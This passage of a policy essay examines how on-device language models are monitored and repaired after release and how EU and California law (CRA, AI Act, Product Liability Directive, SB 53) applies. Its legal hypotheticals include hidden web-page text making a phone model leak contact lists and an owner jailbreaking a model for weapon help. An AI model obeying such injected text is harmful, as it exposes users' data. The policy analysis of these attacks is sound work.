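Understanding some failures requires reading the conversation. In 2025, Apple said it didn't use people's interactions to train its foundation models, but this changed with iOS 27 in September 2026. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that people who turn on Siri AI are now asked to choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". If they agree to share, Apple can use their text and audio from Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve its models. Coverage collected in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) notes that human reviewers may see some of the data.

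Real text can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to count. But the setting covers only those three features, so it wouldn't show what goes wrong when another company's app calls the on-device model. A button for reporting a single answer would require much less of users than a general setting. But phone users, unlike hospitals and the makers of medical devices, have no duty to report problems.

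Providers can also offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Bounties attract skilled people who would otherwise have no reason to report what they find to the provider. These people experiment on their own devices, so no user loses privacy. Bounties work best for attacks that a researcher can demonstrate. Few people will spend months showing that a model is slightly too confident about drug doses unless the provider pays for that too.

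### Laboratories that buy devices

An independent laboratory could buy phones, laptops and cars in ordinary shops and test the models on them. It would read only its own test conversations, so it could monitor the models without compromising users' privacy. Buying in a shop also stops a provider from supplying a specially prepared unit. The laboratory could let some devices update normally, leave others offline for 90 days, and measure how long each one keeps a known flaw. For open-weight models, it could download the files that people use, including the compressed versions.

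Such a laboratory can find rare failures with far fewer devices than a private count needs. A failure that occurs in 1 of 100,000 ordinary conversations may occur in a third of conversations about one medicine. If the laboratory tries that medicine with 20 differently worded questions, it will almost certainly see the failure. But it can't learn how many people ask about the medicine, or what uses it has failed to imagine.

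A private count can show how many devices have had a particular failure. Once the laboratory has described the failure precisely, the provider can send devices a small classifier that recognizes it and ask each one for a single yes or no. If the securely computed total is 10 in a million, the provider can plan an ordinary update, but if it is 40,000 in a million, the provider should probably turn the function off that day.

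## What European and Californian law requires after a model has shipped

So far, providers have mostly decided for themselves whether to fix an on-device model. European law now requires manufacturers to report some security flaws, and from December 2027 it will require them to repair flaws for years after a sale. A second European law will make companies pay for some of the harm caused by a missing update. Both laws are much better suited to hacked phones than to models that give bad advice, and they have little effect on copies of models that people have downloaded.

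### Five years of security updates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, covers hardware and software that people are likely to connect to a network or another device, such as phones, browsers and warehouse robots. Medical devices and cars have their own rules. A hosted chatbot usually falls outside the CRA because its users don't install it, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's final guidance from July 2026.

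Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deal with security flaws for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must tell buyers the month and year when support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, so a robot that was offline for six years could still get a fix released in its first year.

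Several other requirements address problems that on-device models already have.

| Requirement from December 2027 | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Install security updates automatically by default, where applicable, with an easy way to opt out | Chrome might have to let people keep its model and decline updates |
| Ship security fixes separately from new features, where technically feasible | Apple delivered its model fix in a 7 GB system update with new emoji |
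| Publish a description of each fixed vulnerability | Apple's list of security fixes had no entry for its model |
| Report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, and share any fix | A robot maker that repaired a flaw in Gemma would have to tell Google how |

An opt-out would help developers who need a stable version, but it would also let some people keep weak safeguards.

A company may repair only its newest version if users of older versions can switch to it for free and don't have to pay for new hardware or software to do so. Apple could therefore fix a flaw only in iOS 27 for phones that can run it, but during the support period it would have to repair the older version for phones that can't.

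Most of the CRA will not apply to a phone that its maker supplies to the EU market on 10 December 2027, but it will apply to an identical phone supplied two days later. For downloaded software, Orrick explains, the relevant date is when the company first offered that version. A browser version first offered in November 2027 would stay exempt even if someone downloads it in 2028, until the company substantially modifies it. An update that lets a summarizing model control other apps might count as such a modification, since it changes the product's purpose.

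### The 24-hour report

One duty, reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities, has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of such a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Manufacturers file these reports on an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the reports also go to a national response team.

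Suppose Google learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using hidden text on web pages to make the model on its Pixel phones leak contact lists. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Google must also inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that fails to meet these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

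The reporting duty also covers products placed on the market before December 2027. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. But manufacturers only have to report problems they know about, and the provider of an on-device model often knows little about how people use it. The duty to test products regularly, which starts in 2027, should help. Orrick notes that repeating the same tests won't be enough, because manufacturers have to review whether new threats call for new tests.

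### Does an unsafe answer count as a vulnerability?

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a flaw that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. How a language model's failure is classified under these definitions depends heavily on the kind of failure.

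| Event | Is there a vulnerability? | Is a report due within 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use hidden text to make a phone's model leak contacts | Yes | Yes, once the manufacturer knows |
| Researchers show the same attack on their own phones | Yes | No, because nobody has attacked a real user |
| An owner jailbreaks their own model to get help with a weapon | Unclear | No, because the owner agreed to it |
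| A model tells a parent to give a toddler four times the safe dose of a painkiller | Probably not | No |

The second row describes the flaw that RSAC found in Apple's model. As far as anyone knows, no attacker had used it, so the reporting duty would not have applied. If the product had reached the market after December 2027, the duty to repair vulnerabilities "without delay" would have applied, and Apple would have needed a good explanation for taking 160 days.

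The third row is the hard case. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, counts a jailbreak that bypasses a safety policy as a vulnerability. *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, puts more weight on how companies connect models to documents, email and tools, and gives prompt injection that steals data as an example.

The narrower reading is probably right, so a phone maker would have no duty under the CRA to fix most failures to refuse harmful requests. The CRA's security requirements mostly concern unauthorized access and the protection of data and functions, and a model that helps its owner do something harmful hasn't failed to protect the owner's data. NeuralTrust's reading does have some support, because EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to people other than the system's users.

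The EU's general product safety rules may cover some of these failures. Article 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies parts of those rules to risks that the act leaves out, unless a more specific safety law covers those risks. The rules let authorities act against dangerous consumer products, but it is an open question whether bad advice makes a phone a dangerous product.

The Commission is working on guidance about how the CRA and the AI Act interact, including how to report incidents. The minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) give the end of 2026 as a tentative date. The guidance would be a good place to specify which kinds of jailbreak count for reporting.

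### Monitoring and recall under the AI Act

The strictest monitoring rules in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for. Systems that rank job applicants or grade exams, for example, can be high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyze data about its performance throughout its lifetime (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73), which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The normal deadline for a report is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

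An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

A phone's general-purpose model isn't normally a high-risk system, but an app can turn it into part of one. A small company that sells an app using Apple's on-device model to rank job applicants would probably be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to monitor it, even though Apple can replace the model with any system update. The app could keep its own records of requests, answers and system versions.

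The AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It would be a recall if Google deleted Gemini Nano from phones, whereas Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM-2 from Hugging Face resembled a withdrawal.

Because the legal definition of a recall refers to what a measure "aims" to achieve, a public notice asking people to delete their downloaded copies of a model might legally count as a recall even if almost nobody responds. An authority that orders a recall should therefore also ask how many copies are still running.

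### How compute thresholds treat small models

The AI Act has further rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission describes as able to perform many different tasks competently and fit into many different products. If such a model poses a systemic risk, its provider has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The law presumes a systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations (additions and multiplications).

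Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to compute a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 4 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore uses about

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²³ operations,

or roughly one-fortieth of the threshold. To reach 10²⁵, the developer would have to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens.

Many small models train on text that larger models generate, and the total includes the computing used to generate it. If a model with 100 billion weights generated all 10 trillion tokens, at about two operations per weight for each token, this would add 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total would be nearly ten times as high as before but still less than a quarter of the threshold.

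Compute is easy to measure before release, which is an advantage for a legal rule, but it doesn't show how many people use a model or what they use it for. Mistakes that would hardly matter in a laboratory can do widespread harm when a model runs on 140 million devices. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the number of users is one of the criteria. Gemini Nano's reach could therefore count toward designation despite the model's small size.

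The provider of the 4-billion-weight model in this example does have some duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a text model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. The provider of such a model must document it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. None of these duties requires the provider to repair the model after release.

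Under the same guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original compute. Here that would be 8 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning all 4 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/30,000 of that threshold. The people who made most of Gemma's 100,000 variants are therefore very unlikely to be providers under this rule, even if they removed the safeguards.

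### The Commission's power to have a model recalled

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to request a recall has no compute threshold of its own.

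Article 93 mentions systemic risk only for requests to reduce a risk. Read literally, it would therefore let the Commission ask for a recall of a 4-billion-weight model too. In practice, the Commission would have to justify such a drastic step, which would probably be hard if the provider had met its few legal duties. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

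The European Commission can also test a model itself. The AI Act lets it request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and a 2026 Commission regulation sets out how it does the testing. The Commission could download an open-weight model, but it would still need the provider's help to find out which filters, adapters and compression a phone uses.

Google could recall Gemini Nano on connected phones, but it could do little more than warn people who have downloaded copies of Gemma, and a larger fine wouldn't change that.

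### Liability for a missing safety update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't require manufacturers to supply updates, but one that fails to do so may have to pay compensation if its product causes harm. The person harmed must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives member states until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

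The European Union treats software as a product under this directive whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale, or that nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge available at the time. Both defenses would help the developer of a language model, because the model's safety behavior often becomes inadequate only when somebody invents a new attack.

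But according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* and Product Law Perspective (2026), neither defense works if the defect comes from a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. The European Union defines this control to include the ability to supply updates. A company that has built an update channel therefore takes on more risk if it leaves the channel unused, and it can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

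If the owner doesn't install an update the manufacturer has offered, that failure is normally outside the manufacturer's control. This gives companies a strong reason to release a finished fix promptly instead of holding it for the next big system update. A tablet that connects every 90 days is a less clear case, and a court might ask whether the company could have sent the fix on a USB drive.

Liability can also outlast the support period. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, while the CRA may require only five years of support. If a model injures somebody in year eight and its maker could still have sent a fix, the end of support may not be a sufficient defense.

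The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to someone's reputation alone. If a model generates a false claim that someone committed a crime, that person would usually have to rely on defamation law.

Even when a language model's answer leads to an injury, the directive may not apply, because it excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books. A company could argue that a wrong painkiller dose is also information. The better argument is probably that the model is software that was supposed to handle medical questions with care, and that a defect in it produced the wrong dose. An e-book contains what its author wrote, whereas a model's provider can change how the software answers. Courts will have to decide whether to treat the dose as information or as the result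 of a software defect.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers make and supply it outside a commercial activity. People still disagree about how far this exemption goes, according to heise online's *Software providers beware*. A company that builds free software into a product it sells can be liable for the whole product, including the free part.

### California: from shutdown to transparency

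California came closer than the EU to requiring a shutdown mechanism in advance. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, developers would have had to be able to promptly stop a model's training, the model itself, and all derivatives they controlled.

The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so it did not apply to copies that strangers had downloaded. A developer required to be able to stop every copy could never have published weights. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* similarly limited reports of safety incidents to the model and the derivatives that its developer controlled. Under this rule, a developer could have known that somebody was using a modified copy in an attack and not had to report it.

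Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive systems could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That objection applies directly to on-device models. Yet SB 53, the law he signed a year later, also has a compute threshold, set at 10²⁶ operations. The 4-billion-weight model was trained with about one four-hundredth of that.

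California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models above a training-compute threshold, which it calls frontier models, to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The law does not require developers to shut down a model.

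Members of the public can also report such incidents, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Public reporting would be useful for on-device models, whose providers see little of how they are used. But SB 53 covers only very serious incidents involving frontier models, so it does not help someone whose on-device model made up a medicine. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* notes that the state must begin annual reviews of the definition of a frontier model by January 2027. The reviewers could recommend a criterion based on the number of users.

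### One flaw on a phone and on a laptop

Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that hidden text can make models built on Gemma 4 leak personal data, and criminals start using the attack. Anna and Ben both live in the EU. Anna has a new Pixel phone with Gemini Nano 4, and Ben runs Gemma 4 on his laptop with Ollama.

| Law | Gemini Nano on Anna's phone | Gemma on Ben's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| CRA | Google must report the attacks when it learns of them, tell Anna, and supply a fix | Google's duties depend on whether Gemma counts as software and as a commercial product |
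| AI Act | The Commission could ask for a recall that deletes the model | The Commission could ask for the same, but Google can't delete Ben's copy |
| Product Liability Directive | Google may be liable for covered damage if it fails to supply a fix | Google may be exempt if it supplies Gemma outside a commercial activity |
| SB 53 | The model is too small to be a frontier model | The same |

If Anna had a Samsung phone instead, Samsung would be its manufacturer under the CRA and would have to make sure Google's component got fixed. Google would still deliver the new model through AICore, so the two companies would need to agree on who warns whom.

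Ben's case is uncertain, partly because a file that contains only weights doesn't fit the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of software well. The Act defines software as computer code. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), divides code into machine code and source code, while weights are numbers rather than instructions. A program that includes a model fits the definition easily.

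If weights count as software, the next question is whether Google supplies Gemma commercially. According to Orrick, free software can still be on the market if the company uses it to make money from other products or services. Google could argue that people can run Gemma without paying, but a regulator could point to the paid cloud services on which Google also offers it. A license that restricts how people may use the weights would weaken Google's claim to the open-source exemption.

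The law has a clearer effect when a company sells a product with Gemma inside. CMS explains that a company that builds a model into a product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer under the CRA, even if somebody else trained the model. A robot maker would have to check Gemma before using it, list the robot's software components, and keep the robot secure for the support period. Google can only publish a fix, but the maker can deliver it to the robots. Lawmakers would probably protect more people by making these companies responsible for open-weight models than by trying to reach every private copy.

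### Objections from open-source developers and consumer groups

Open-source developers objected strongly to early versions of the CRA. The Open Source Initiative argued in *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* that no simple test of commercial activity would suit every way of developing software. It added that even large foundations don't employ people to check legal compliance. Unlike a company, a project that gives its software away has no sales revenue to pay for that work.

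Alden (2025), in *Open source and the Cyber Resilience Act*, reports that open-source projects now generally have minimal requirements under the Act. Organizations that support such projects over the long term have lighter duties and can't be fined under the Act. Volunteers who publish a fine-tuned model for free are probably safe, though they may still worry because the status of model weights is unclear.

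These exemptions leave owners of free models with less protection. Someone harmed by a bad model may not care whether its developer charged for it. The exemptions still seem right for volunteers, who might otherwise stop publishing. They are harder to justify for a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, so the test of commercial activity is worth having even though it is difficult to apply.

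Consumer groups have mostly wanted the laws to go further. BEUC, which represents consumer organizations across Europe, wanted manufacturers to supply security updates for a product's whole expected life. The final CRA comes close to requiring this, because five years of updates is normally the minimum rather than the maximum. But manufacturers make the first estimate of how long people will use a product, and a short estimate saves them money.

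BEUC also wanted manufacturers to carry the burden of proof in liability cases, since injured people can't inspect complicated technology. The directive keeps the burden on the injured person but lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume a defect. For an on-device model, there may be no evidence to disclose, because the provider never received the conversation and the phone may not have kept it. Anna could prove what answer she got from her phone only if it had saved the answer and the version of the model that produced it.
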